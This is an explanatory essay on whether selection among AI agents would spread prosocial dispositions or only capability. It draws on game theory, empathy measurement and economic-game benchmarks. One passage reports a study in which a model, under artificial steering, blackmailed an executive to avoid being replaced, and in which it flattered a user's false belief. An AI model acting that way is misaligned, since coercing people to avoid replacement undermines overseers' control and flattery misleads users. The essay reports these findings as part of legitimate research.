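# Whether selection would favour prosocial or merely capable artificial agents

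## How selection can act on artificial agents

An artificial agent is a computer program that takes in information, then chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal. Most agents today combine a large language model (a neural network that has learned to produce text), a set of written instructions, and software that lets the model search the web, run code or spend money. People make many versions of these agents, copy and alter the ones that serve them well, and drop the rest. Some agents already rewrite parts of their own code. Biologists have studied the same pattern of copying, alteration and loss since Darwin, because it shaped the social behaviour of animals as well as their bodies.

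Selection might spread prosocial dispositions among artificial agents, meaning lasting tendencies to act for the benefit of others, whatever causes them. Or it might spread only instrumental capability, the ability to achieve goals across many environments, whatever those goals are. An agent can have both, so whether the two traits compete is an open question. Answering it takes some evolutionary theory, to establish when selection happens, and a little game theory, to work out how selection affects agents that help one another.

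### Variation, heredity and differential propagation

In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the biologist Richard Lewontin gave the most widely used statement of the requirements for natural selection. He reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals differ from one another (variation), they survive and reproduce at different rates depending on those differences (differential propagation), and offspring resemble their parents in how well they survive and reproduce (heredity). While all three hold, the population evolves. Here, a variant's fitness is the expected rate at which it gets copied or kept relative to its rivals.

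Lewontin left the mechanism of inheritance open, so it could be genetic or cultural. The argument also doesn't require a struggle over scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster than the other. This matters for software, which is easy to copy and where two products can both be growing. If businesses install one kind of agent twice as often as another, its share of the population rises even if nobody removes any copies of the other.

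Several parts of an AI system could carry inherited traits. The most obvious is the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Copying a weight file gives perfect heredity, but *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) points out that a perfect copy brings no variation, so a model that spread by copying its own file would replicate without evolving. Developers introduce variation when they fine-tune a model (train it further on a narrower set of examples), distil it (train a new model on its outputs), or build the next generation with a different mix of data. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) treats these steps as the reproduction and mutation of whole models.

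Hintze also produced variation without any human editing. A very small language model wrote out a text that was both the program for building its successor and the successor's training data. Over three generations, 14, 15 and 14 of every 20 offspring were exact copies, and none of the altered ones worked. Hintze then added comments to the text, which the computer ignores, so that a misspelling there could survive. All 20 offspring of one misspelt model inherited the misspelling. Hintze judges that it is, for now, technically and economically infeasible for large models to reproduce by teaching their offspring, so people still do most of the copying.

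System prompts are far easier to vary. They are plain-language instructions that an operator places before every conversation, and anyone can rewrite one in a minute. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) used a simple model of operators who drop the prompts that fail and copy the ones that work. The agents differed only in their prompts, and their replacements inherited nothing else. The surrounding software can also vary, including which tools the agent has, what it stores in memory and how it checks its work. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a working example described by Lo and Zhao (2026) in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, agents modify their own code, test the resulting variants and keep the successful changes for later generations.

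Customer choice is enough to make some artificial agents spread more than others. For example, a company might try two assistants, keep the one that closes more support tickets and recommend it to a partner firm, or a programmer might switch from one coding agent to another. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from open competition.

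The three conditions are easy to meet, however. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich stress that a process can meet them weakly or strongly. Most computer viruses, for example, reproduce at different rates but have no source of new variation. In AI, engineers often introduce changes deliberately and in large leaps, and good ideas soon spread between competing companies, so lineages mix. Dalla Riva concedes that the assumptions behind his population model are more plausible in small laboratory populations than in commercial markets. Evolutionary models of AI are therefore approximations. They should work best where there are many variants and people copy them often, choosing which to copy by their results.

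### Selection, learning and training

A population's behaviour can also change without selection. Suppose that 80 of 100 agents always help others and 20 never do, so agents help in 80 percent of encounters. A year later, they help in only 40 percent. This may be selection, with operators having replaced 40 of the helpers with copies of the non-helpers, or it may be learning, with every helper having found that helping used too many of its resources and begun to help only half the time. Anyone who only counted acts of help would see the same decline in both cases.

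Lo and Zhao formally model the difference between selection and learning. Their population has two lineages, each with an inherited probability of taking a given action. The average behaviour is the mean of these probabilities, weighted by each lineage's share of the population. Selection changes the shares, while learning moves each probability a fixed fraction of the remaining distance towards the best behaviour in each generation. The two can also combine. If an agent writes the lessons of its work into a memory file and its operator copies both, the copies inherit what the original learned. Lo and Zhao call this Lamarckian evolution, after the naturalist who believed that animals pass on traits acquired during life.

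Selection can only spread behaviour that some variant already shows, whereas a learning agent can arrive at behaviour that none of its predecessors had. In Lo and Zhao's model, which leaves out mutation, the time a population needs to adapt by selection alone grows with the logarithm of how rare the better variant is at the start, and the population never adapts if no such variant exists. Selection also differs from learning in requiring neither motive nor awareness. An agent that never finds out how well it is doing can still belong to a lineage that is disappearing, and a lineage of agents that keep everything for themselves can spread without any of them wanting this.

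Training by gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts a single model that has no rivals. An algorithm measures the model's error on a batch of examples, computes how to change each weight to reduce that error, adjusts all the weights slightly, and repeats this many times. Dalla Riva calls this "developmental optimisation" and likens it to an organism's growth. On his account, selection acts on finished models and their lineages, when people retain them, deploy them, build on them or abandon them. Even if a developer succeeds completely in training a model to be generous, customers may still prefer a competitor's model that is not. Evidence about what training can produce therefore does not settle what will spread, or vice versa.

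### The donation game

The donation game is the simplest case for studying what selection does to helpful agents. Each of two players may pay a cost c to give the other a larger benefit b. A player who pays is a cooperator, and a player who does not is a defector. For example, suppose two agents work for different firms, and each can spend a dollar of computing time on a result that would save the other firm three dollars, so that b = 3 and c = 1. *From Local to Global Dilemmas in Social Networks* gives the payoffs as b − c for each player when both cooperate, −c for a cooperator who meets a defector, b for a defector who meets a cooperator, and 0 for each player when both defect. In this example, the payoffs are 2, −1, 3 and 0 dollars.

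| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 − 1 = 2 | −1 |
| **You defect** | 3 | 0 |

Defecting earns you 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. You get 3 instead of 2 if the other player cooperates, and 0 instead of −1 if they defect. But both players earn 2 if they both cooperate and nothing if they both defect. Games with this structure are called prisoner's dilemmas.

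Now put many such agents in a well-mixed population, where each meets partners at random and its own type has no influence on whom it meets. Let x be the share of cooperators. Any agent then meets a cooperator with probability x and receives, on average, 3x. Cooperators also pay 1 every time. Their expected payoffs are

- cooperators: 2x + (−1)(1 − x) = 3x − 1
- defectors: 3x + 0(1 − x) = 3x

Defectors earn exactly 1 more than cooperators at every value of x, the share of cooperators in the population. The population's average payoff is 2x, so it falls steadily from 2 to 0 as the cooperators disappear. A cooperator in a population that is 90 percent cooperative earns 1.7, far more than the 0.3 a defector earns in a population that is 10 percent cooperative. But the cooperator competes only with the defectors in its own population, who earn 2.7.

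Turning payoffs into population change requires a rule for who gets copied. The standard one for very large populations is the replicator equation, which *Investment preference promotes cooperation in spatial public goods game* writes for two types as

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(P_C − P_D),

where P_C and P_D are the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors. In the donation game the last bracket is always −1, so x falls whenever both types are present. The ratio of cooperators to defectors shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 in each unit of time. Starting from 99 cooperators for every defector, the two types are level after 4.6 units, and after 9.2 there are 99 defectors for every cooperator. The average payoff has meanwhile dropped from 1.98 to 0.02.

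Real populations are finite, and real users choose with imperfect information. A second rule allows for both. One player, i, compares its payoff π with that of another player, j, and, as *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) writes the rule, copies j with probability

1 / (1 + exp[β(π_i − π_j)]).

This is the Fermi imitation rule, named after a function from statistical physics. The number β sets how strongly payoffs affect copying. At β = 0, the probability of copying is 0.5 whatever the payoffs. At β = 1, with defectors ahead by 1, a cooperator who looks at a defector switches with probability 0.73, and a defector who looks at a cooperator switches with probability 0.27. At large β, the lower earner almost always copies the higher earner. The rule is a reasonable first model of a firm that looks at a competitor's results and decides whether to change its agent. *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion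 and Fixation* likens the noise to a temperature. When the noise is high (β is low), chance dominates, and a few defectors in a small population may die out before they spread. Even so, cooperation will most probably die out in a well-mixed population.

Even a population made up entirely of cooperators is vulnerable to defectors, because cooperation is not evolutionarily stable. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if no rare alternative can spread once nearly everyone plays it. This requires the established strategy to earn more against itself than the newcomer earns against it, or to earn the same and do better against the newcomer than the newcomer does against itself. Defection meets this condition, since defectors earn 0 against each other and a lone cooperator among them earns −1. But a lone defector among cooperators earns 3, more than the 2 that cooperators earn with each other, so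 defection can spread. One developer who ships an agent that takes help and gives none is therefore enough to start cooperation's decline.

Capability behaves differently under the same rules. Suppose some agents do their own work more efficiently and so earn an extra 2 in every round. They keep that advantage whichever agents they interact with, so selection spreads them from any starting share. If the efficient agents are also cooperators, they earn 3x + 1 against the ordinary defectors' 3x, and cooperation spreads along with efficiency until an efficient defector appears and earns 3x + 2. Capability and cooperation are compatible in this model, but a capable agent earns more by defecting.

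Defectors stay ahead by the same amount however large the benefit is. If b were 300 instead of 3, cooperators would earn 300x − 1 and defectors 300x, so defectors would still be ahead by 1. Cooperators and defectors receive the benefit equally often, so it cancels and only the cost remains. A costly prosocial trait can therefore spread in its own right only if cooperators receive the benefits of cooperation more often than defectors do, or if what is rewarded changes so that helping others itself brings an agent more copies.

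## What empathy and prosociality are, and how they are measured

The donation game records only who donates. An agent that gives up 1 unit so that another gains 3 counts as a cooperator whether it cares about the other agent, expects a favour in return or follows a fixed rule. Knowing who donates is enough to work out which behaviour will spread while conditions stay the same, but predicting what an agent will do when conditions change also requires knowing why it donated. The usual words for this ("empathy", "altruism", "selfish") each have more than one meaning.

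### Empathy, compassion and altruism

Psychologists divide empathy into parts, which Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) list in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* as perspective taking, sharing another's feelings, and wanting to help someone in distress. Perspective taking belongs to cognitive empathy, the ability to work out what another agent believes, wants or feels. Sharing feelings belongs to affective empathy, which is being moved by another's state so that it changes what one wants. Nobody has settled whether a machine can feel anything, so affective empathy in a machine means the functional equivalent, in which signs of another's distress change the machine's choices as being moved would change a person's.

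Compassion is the desire to help, and it doesn't require sharing the other person's feelings. A nurse can want to relieve a patient's fear without being afraid, while a visitor who becomes afraid too may leave the room instead of helping.

Cooperation is behaviour in which an agent does its part in something that benefits others, as a donor does in the donation game. A prosocial disposition has to last, so one donation is only weak evidence of it.

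In *Unto Others* (1998), the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson distinguished two meanings of "altruism". Evolutionary altruism is behaviour that lowers the actor's fitness and raises another's, regardless of motive. Psychological altruism is wanting another's good for its own sake, not just as a means to something else, regardless of the effect on fitness. If I want my business partner to stay healthy only because the firm would fail without her, that is not psychological altruism.

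Evolutionary and psychological altruism can each occur without the other. If payoffs determine who gets copied, a donation in a well-mixed population is evolutionary altruism even when the donor is a two-line program that always donates. A mother who loves her child for its own sake is a psychological altruist, yet caring for the child usually raises her fitness. "Selfish" has the same ambiguity. Biologists apply it to behaviour that spreads the actor's own kind at others' expense, so a program with no desires can behave selfishly.

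### Four hard cases

Cognitive empathy, the ability to understand what other people think and feel, is best counted as part of instrumental capability, because it is useful to both a swindler and a nurse. To sell a worthless investment, a swindler has to know what his victim believes, what she fears and which reassurance will work. He may understand her better than her friends do without feeling any compassion for her.

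A worker ant, by contrast, typically leaves few or no offspring and spends her life feeding the queen's. This is extreme evolutionary altruism, judged by its effect on her own reproduction, but it does not require her to have any idea of what is good for another ant.

A trader who deals honestly for profit cooperates without being an altruist in either sense. Suppose she and her supplier exchange favours every month, and each favour is worth 3 to the receiver and costs the giver 1, so each earns 2 a month. If she cheats once, she earns 3 that month, but the supplier leaves and she earns nothing afterwards. Honesty raises her own payoff, and she wants the supplier to do well only because she profits from it. In the last month before she retires, she has no motive to stay honest.

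The hardest case is a language model that sounds caring, because a caring tone can be added to an existing answer. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) describes instructions for rewriting a model's replies in "caring, personal language" that validated the user's feelings, without changing any of the factual content. Someone who read only the rewritten replies could not tell whether anything besides the style had changed.

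Looking inside the model gives better evidence. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic had the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about 171 emotions and extracted the pattern of internal activity that went with each. They could then measure a pattern during a conversation or strengthen it artificially. In one test, a user said they felt great after taking the painkiller Tylenol. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to a life-threatening 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" pattern grew stronger, although the user expressed no fear. The model was tracking the danger to the user, not just copying the user's mood. In another test, strengthening the "blissful" pattern while the model read about an activity made it choose that activity more often, and strengthening the "hostile"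 pattern made it choose the activity less often.

Functional affective empathy would need both of these links, from another's situation to an internal state and from that state to a choice. Sofroniew and colleagues demonstrated them in separate experiments, and they stress that none of this implies that the model feels anything. Emotion-like states also do not always lead to kind behaviour. Strengthening the "loving" pattern led the model to tell a frightened user, who believed that their paintings predicted disasters, that the ability was a gift. Without the change, the model had politely disagreed and suggested a way to test the belief. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern in an earlier version of the model raised its rate of blackmail from 22 to 72 percent in a scenario where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced.

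### What selection can act on

Selection acts directly on behaviour and its effects, so motives affect selection only where they lead to different behaviour. If two agents behave identically in every situation they meet, operators will copy them equally often, even if one is compassionate and the other is calculating.

Suppose a compassionate agent and a calculating agent both donate whenever the partner could retaliate, which happens in nine encounters out of ten. In the tenth, the compassionate agent still gives up 1 and the calculating agent gives up nothing. The calculating agent is then ahead by an average of 0.1 per encounter, and selection works slowly against compassion. If partners could tell the two apart and preferred to deal with the compassionate one, it might have the advantage instead. Compassion could also spread by being inherited together with something else that operators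 want.

People who breed AI models can also inspect a model's internal activity and use it to decide which version to keep. Even then, they are selecting on a measurement, which may not correspond to the motive they want. The same caution applies to every test of machine empathy. Researchers mostly use ratings and questionnaires, theory-of-mind tests, and economic games.

### Ratings of replies and questionnaires

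In the most common test, people rate written replies to someone in distress. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite a review in which all 19 measured effects favoured AI-written replies over human ones, by an average of about half a standard deviation. In their own comparison, which used 101 Reddit posts by people seeking support, replies by people with a background in psychology scored 3.71 on average, and those by three language models scored between 4.14 and 4.20.

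They then sorted the text of the replies into ten tactics, such as paraphrasing, validating feelings and giving advice. A typical model reply paraphrases the post and validates the writer's feelings, may add sympathy or encouragement, and then gives advice and information. One extended template of this kind fitted 83 to 90 percent of the models' replies and accounted for most of the text in those replies. Human replies varied more. The models never mentioned an experience of their own, whereas 68 percent of the replies from Reddit did. A model can therefore get high ratings by reliably producing a form of reply that people like.

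The ratings also depend on who readers think wrote the reply. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues ran nine studies with 6,282 participants, in which an AI wrote all the replies and only the label differed. Participants rated the replies labelled as human more empathic and more supportive. The review *AI-Generated Empathy* found across the literature that readers prefer the AI's wording but rate text lower when they believe an AI produced it. One explanation, from *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026), is that people value empathy partly as a sign of future closeness and commitment, and automated empathy is a poor sign of either. If that is right, a rating of a single reply leaves out much of what people want from empathy.

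In humans too, the empathy someone expresses can differ from the empathy they feel. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (2026), 968 people tried to comfort a language model that described realistic troubles. They reported feeling empathy but systematically failed to express it, and personalised coaching helped them express it better. Someone who cares can therefore be rated as less empathic than a reply written from a template.

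A model can also be rated highly for empathy while giving bad advice. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, trained the model Llama-3.1-8B further on conversations rewritten in a warm tone. Its score for empathy on a counselling test rose from 3.47 to 4.28, while its accuracy on a test of truthfulness fell from 0.74 to 0.65. Training on the same conversations without the warm tone also reduced accuracy to 0.65, so warmth did not cause that loss, contrary to what the 2025 study of warm models had suggested. But because the empathy score rose as the model became less reliable, it is hard to read the score as a measure of concern for the user.

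Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, gave 24 models a 15-item self-report questionnaire on altruism and, in a separate experiment, 17 forced-choice scenarios, such as keeping $100 or donating all of it. The models averaged 5.65 out of 7 on the questionnaire, which Andric converts to 77.5 percent. In the scenarios they chose the altruistic option 65.6 percent of the time, with individual models ranging from 48 to 85 percent. Andric interprets the difference as overconfidence, but this is doubtful because a score of 77.5 percent on an attitude scale is not a prediction of choosing the altruistic option 77.5 percent of the time.

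The comparison between models is more informative. Models that described themselves as more altruistic were only somewhat more likely to choose altruistically (a correlation of 0.36), and with 24 models this could be due to chance. The choice test also has weaknesses. In a pilot that included a balanced third option, every model chose that option every time. In the final version, the models were advising a friend, so any generosity they recommended was with the friend's money.

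### Theory-of-mind tests

Theory of mind is the ability to track other people's mental states, and the classic test is the false-belief task. In the version described in *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". A child or a model passes by answering that the character thinks there is chocolate inside. When Michal Kosinski gave GPT-4 forty newly written tasks of this kind, it solved about as many as a six-year-old. Tomer Ullman objected that small changes to the tasks made the earlier GPT-3.5 fail. When the bag was transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn, the model still often answered "chocolate".

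Those results are now several model generations old. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) cites a newer study of 41 open-weight models, which found that larger models are more sensitive to what a character knows, and that the statistics of language do not fully account for the corresponding effect in people. A paper cited in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026) reports "adult human performance" in its title, on higher-order tasks, which test beliefs about beliefs. Performance still depends on the format of the test. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which models play roles and state their thoughts before each line of dialogue. Strong models did worse than people on it, particularly on false beliefs. The survey also repeats the standard objection that the classic tests and their answers are common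 in training data.

In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) traced how a mid-sized model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, passes the task. They found one group of components that registers when a representation differs from the current state of the world, and another that retrieves the answer. The mechanism is not specific to minds, because it also handles out-of-date photographs, which misrepresent the world but involve no beliefs. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model performs additional computations specific to beliefs.

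For a question about selection, how well an agent predicts other people matters more than the mechanism it uses. A sales agent that knows what customers mistakenly believe can correct them or exploit them, and a general-purpose method of tracking beliefs would serve either purpose equally well. Even a perfect score on every theory-of-mind test would not show whether an agent helps people or exploits them.

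### Economic games

Games come closer to measuring prosocial behaviour, because a player must give something up to help. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents Under Policy-Induced Inequities*, found that simulated agents helped others in many everyday situations and punished unfair treatment of third parties. Unfair policies made them less helpful. However, agents in these games usually give up only points in a prompt, which they could not have used for anything else. Researchers can also easily mistake a habit of giving up points for generosity, unless the experiment includes a situation in which doing so helps nobody.

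*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) included such a situation. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player privately puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool, and everyone then sees what the others contributed. If the pool reaches 120, players keep what they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe destroys all their savings with probability p. An equal share of the target is 20 units, or 2 per round.

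Each player expects to keep 40(1 − p) if nobody pays, and keeps 20 for certain if everybody pays 20, so the two are equal at p = 0.5. At a risk of 0.9, paying leaves each player with 20 instead of an expected 4, so the group should pay. At 0.1, paying leaves 20 instead of an expected 36. At zero risk the savings are safe, and units put into the pool are lost because the pool is never paid out.

Huynh and colleagues tested five models of the kind a company might deploy in large numbers. In the main experiment, six copies of one model played together at eleven levels of risk. At every risk level above zero, Grok 4.20 contributed far more than an equal share, and the other four models contributed about 20 units each. Human groups in the original version of the experiment responded much more to risk, reaching the target in half of their games at a risk of 0.9 and in none at 0.1.

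At zero risk, every model except GPT-5.6 Luna kept paying. The researchers then changed the prompt. The original prompt called the pool a "climate account" and told players that the group "must" reach the target, but did not state the player's own goal. One variant replaced the loaded wording with neutral terms. Another kept the neutral terms and added that only the player's own final cash payoff mattered. The table shows the average number of units each player paid, out of 40.

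| Model | Zero risk, original prompt | Zero risk, neutral wording | Zero risk, selfish goal | Risk 0.1, selfish goal | Risk 0.9, selfish goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

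Neutral wording made little difference. The selfish goal nearly stopped Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash-Lite from paying at zero risk, but at a risk of 0.1 they again paid about 20 units to avoid an expected loss of 4, which extreme caution could explain. Only GPT-5.6 Luna paid little at low risk and a full share at high risk. The instruction barely changed Grok's behaviour.

Given a group target and a number of rounds, most of these models contribute an equal share or more, even at zero risk. This looks more like a default than caution or concern for others, neither of which can explain contributing when there is nothing to fear and nobody gains. The models may be treating the target as the operator's wish, which would be obedience rather than concern for the other players. Two other results fit this explanation. When asked separately, Claude Haiku, Gemini Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly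 identified which strategy earned more at a given risk, but their contributions hardly changed with the risk. When five scripted partners never contributed, Qwen and Grok each put in more than 11 additional units after the target had become unreachable.

This doesn't prove that the models lack concern for others. Huynh and colleagues tried only one phrasing of the selfish goal, and they never gave the models the group's payoff as a goal. But a benchmark that included only the high-risk games would have rated Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash-Lite as highly prosocial because of payments that they also made when paying helped no one.

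Huynh and colleagues also used the Fermi imitation rule and the payoffs from the original prompt to calculate which model would spread if players copied those who earned more. Within a single game, whoever pays less earns more, because all six players share the same pool and face the same catastrophe. Qwen tended to pay slightly less than its partners. It typically paid 2 units a round for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, which often left the group just short of the target.

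In a population of six, all at one table, Qwen came out ahead at all three risk levels tested (0.1, 0.5 and 0.9). At a risk of 0.9, the selected population reached the target 47 percent of the time, against 76 percent for a model picked at random. In a population of thirty, with tables drawn at random, Gemini Flash-Lite took over almost completely at risks of 0.5 and 0.9. It contributed exactly the fair share and always reached the target when playing with its own copies. At 0.1, where contributing isn't worthwhile for the group, Qwen won in the larger population as well. The reversal depends on whether players compete only with the partners they have just let down. It also requires fairly strong selection. With β at 0.1 instead of 1, GPT-5.6 Luna narrowly led the population of six at the two higher risks.

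Qwen skipped the last payment about as often when the group needed it as when it did not, so it seems to have been going by which round it was. Its behaviour was selfish in the biologist's sense but showed no sign of a selfish aim. Gemini Flash-Lite's success in the larger population also did not depend on any concern for its partners. In both cases, selection favoured a habit because of its effects.

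Cooperation also changes with features of a game that should make no difference. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, had five commercial models play 10,000 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas, each against a copy of itself. They multiplied all the payoffs by factors from 0.01 to 1,000, which leaves the best choice unchanged, just as switching from dollars to cents would. Yet Grok 4.20's rate of cooperation ranged from 27 to 91 percent across the scales, and Qwen became slightly less cooperative as the stakes rose. Instructions about character were also unreliable, since at every scale Qwen and Grok cooperated more when told "You are selfish" than when told "You are cooperative".

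Pooled across the five models, cooperation increased with the stakes, mainly because of Grok and GPT-5.4 Nano. Evolutionary theory predicts the opposite for a population under selection. If the benefit and cost in the donation game are ten times larger, defectors are 10 ahead instead of 1. At β = 1, a cooperator who compares itself with a defector then switches to defecting almost every time, instead of with probability 0.73. Han and colleagues computed an evolutionary baseline for four simple strategies in their own game. When the stakes were multiplied by 0.25 or more, unconditional defectors made up between 45 and 100 percent of the baseline population, while only 26 to 31 percent of the models' games resembled unconditional defection.

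Han and colleagues note that the gap is in the direction a prosocial preference would produce, but they also list other possible explanations, including the way models process small fractions and the parts of the prompt that stay the same when the payoffs change. The gap also does not count against the evolutionary prediction, because nobody in the experiment copied the models that earned more or dropped those that earned less.

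## Whether capability brings cooperation with it

Operators who keep the agents that do the best work are selecting for capability, whether or not they care how the agents treat one another. This selection will also spread prosociality if more capable agents tend to be more prosocial, and reduce it if they tend to be less so. Finding out which is the case requires a definition of capability that does not assume any particular goal.

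### A measure of capability

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter supplied such a definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). After surveying the definitions psychologists had given, they concluded that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which is what instrumental capability means here. They then turned the sentence into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in the set E.

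- π is the agent. Formally, it is a rule that gives the probability of each action, given everything the agent has observed, received and done so far.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1. A game, a puzzle or a job can all be environments.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1.
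- E is the set of all such environments that a computer could simulate.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight the environment carries in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the resulting score.

Suppose there are only two environments, one that takes 3 bits to describe and one that takes 5, with weights of 1/8 and 1/32. A specialist that gets a reward of 1 in the complex environment and 0 in the simple one scores 0.03. A generalist that gets 0.5 in both scores 0.08. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter give a very low score to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played superb chess and could do nothing else.

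Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) tried to turn Υ into a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. The weights are also open to dispute. They are meant to reward agents for applying Occam's razor, which favours the simplest explanation that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects this use of the razor. Different weights would rank some agents differently but would not add concern for others to the measure.

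Goals enter the formula only through the reward, which the environment supplies. In a donation game where donating takes 1 unit from the donor and gives the other player 3, a capable agent will learn not to donate if its reward is its own payoff, because donating lowers that payoff by 1. The same agent will learn to donate if its reward is the sum of both players' payoffs, because donating raises the sum by 2. It could get the maximum score in both environments. A high Υ means that an agent quickly learns what is rewarded and obtains it, but doesn't show what the agent would pursue outside the test.

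### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at predicting, planning and matching means to ends. The main argument for the thesis is that these skills concern which actions lead to which outcomes, while a goal is a ranking of the outcomes, so the ranking can change without changing the skills. For example, a programmer can make a chess program look for losing moves instead of winning ones by reversing a single sign, and it will still search just as deeply.

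Bostrom's thesis that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal allows some exceptions. A very simple system cannot hold a very complicated goal, and an agent that wanted above all to become stupid would not stay intelligent for long. Some philosophers also object that anyone who fully understood why suffering is bad would want to prevent it, so a sufficiently intelligent agent would end up with moral goals. Bostrom answered that such understanding, if it exists, may require more than skill at planning.

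Even if the thesis is true, we can infer little from it about what selection would produce, because it concerns which combinations of traits are possible, not how common they are. For example, a tall person can have small feet, but breeding people for height would still produce larger feet on average.

Suppose two populations each have 100 agents, of which 50 are capable and 50 are prosocial. In the first, 40 of the capable agents and 10 of the others are prosocial. In the second, 10 of the capable agents and 40 of the others are. Both populations contain all four combinations of the two traits, as the orthogonality thesis allows. If operators now keep only the capable agents, the prosocial share rises from 50 to 80 percent in the first population and falls from 50 to 20 percent in the second.

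### Intelligence and cooperation in animals and people

The human brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's weight but uses about 20 percent of its oxygen, so it must have brought benefits that outweighed its energy use. McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012), in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, describe the most influential explanation, the social intelligence hypothesis, which holds that the demands of living with others drove the evolution of intelligence. One version, the anthropologist Robin Dunbar's social brain hypothesis, links large brains to maintaining relationships in large groups. Another, the "Machiavellian intelligence" of the primatologists Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten, emphasises the ability to outwit companions and rivals. Byrne and Nadia Corp later reported that primate species with a larger neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, deceive one another more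 often.

Both versions hold that social life produced intelligence, but it does not follow that intelligence produces cooperation. McNally and colleagues also mention a proposed pattern in which the most cooperative species are either very intelligent, like humans and some whales, or hardly intelligent at all, like microbes and ants. Ants cooperate because they are close relatives, which does not require intelligence.

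To study the connection directly, McNally and colleagues evolved small simulated neural networks. Each of 50 networks played every other in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs followed a donation game in which cooperating gave the partner 5 points and took 1 from the cooperator, with 2 points added for everyone. A network could have up to 20 internal nodes, half for computation and half for memory. The researchers measured intelligence by the number of nodes, and each node reduced a network's fitness. A network with no internal nodes could only always cooperate or always defect, while larger ones could respond to what a partner had done. Networks reproduced in proportion to their payoffs, with mutation, for 50,000 generations, and the researchers repeated the process ten times.

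Selection for intelligence was strongest just as cooperation began to spread from near zero. At that point, a network that could tell cooperators from defectors was able to direct its help to the cooperators. Yet more intelligent populations cooperated slightly less on average (a rank correlation of −0.23). In a second game, in which a cooperator shares in the benefit it creates, the correlation was near zero (0.009). In both games, more intelligent populations reached greater extremes of cooperation and of defection.

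This happens because the population goes through a cycle. Intelligent networks that discriminate first make cooperation common. Networks that always cooperate then do equally well and avoid the fitness penalty for the nodes, so they spread. Because they are easy to exploit, defectors return, along with intelligent networks that cooperate at first and then stop, and both undermine cooperation.

Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025) report a more favourable result in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*. They designed an agent that estimates the probability p that its partner shares its values, and weights the partner's payoff by p. In their example, the agent can either keep its money or pay 1 to give its partner 3. It values giving at 3p − 1, so it gives whenever p is above one third. It starts with p at one half, so it gives at first. If the partner had no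 grounds for distrust and keeps its money anyway, p drops to about 2 percent (at the rate of accidental moves used in most of the simulations), and the agent stops giving.

In simulated populations of ten, with an average benefit of 5 and a cost of 1, selfish agents won when each pair met only once or twice. With three or more meetings, the mind-reading cooperators became the most common type. They also won when pairs met only once, if enough of the others were watching. In most of the conditions tested, they outcompeted older strategies such as tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move.

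In the study by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, understanding other minds clearly helps cooperation spread. But the researchers gave that understanding to the cooperators, who defeated simpler rivals. A selfish agent with the same ability to read minds might have passed for a cooperator until the last meeting. The researchers also point out that the cooperators care only about agents they believe to be like themselves.

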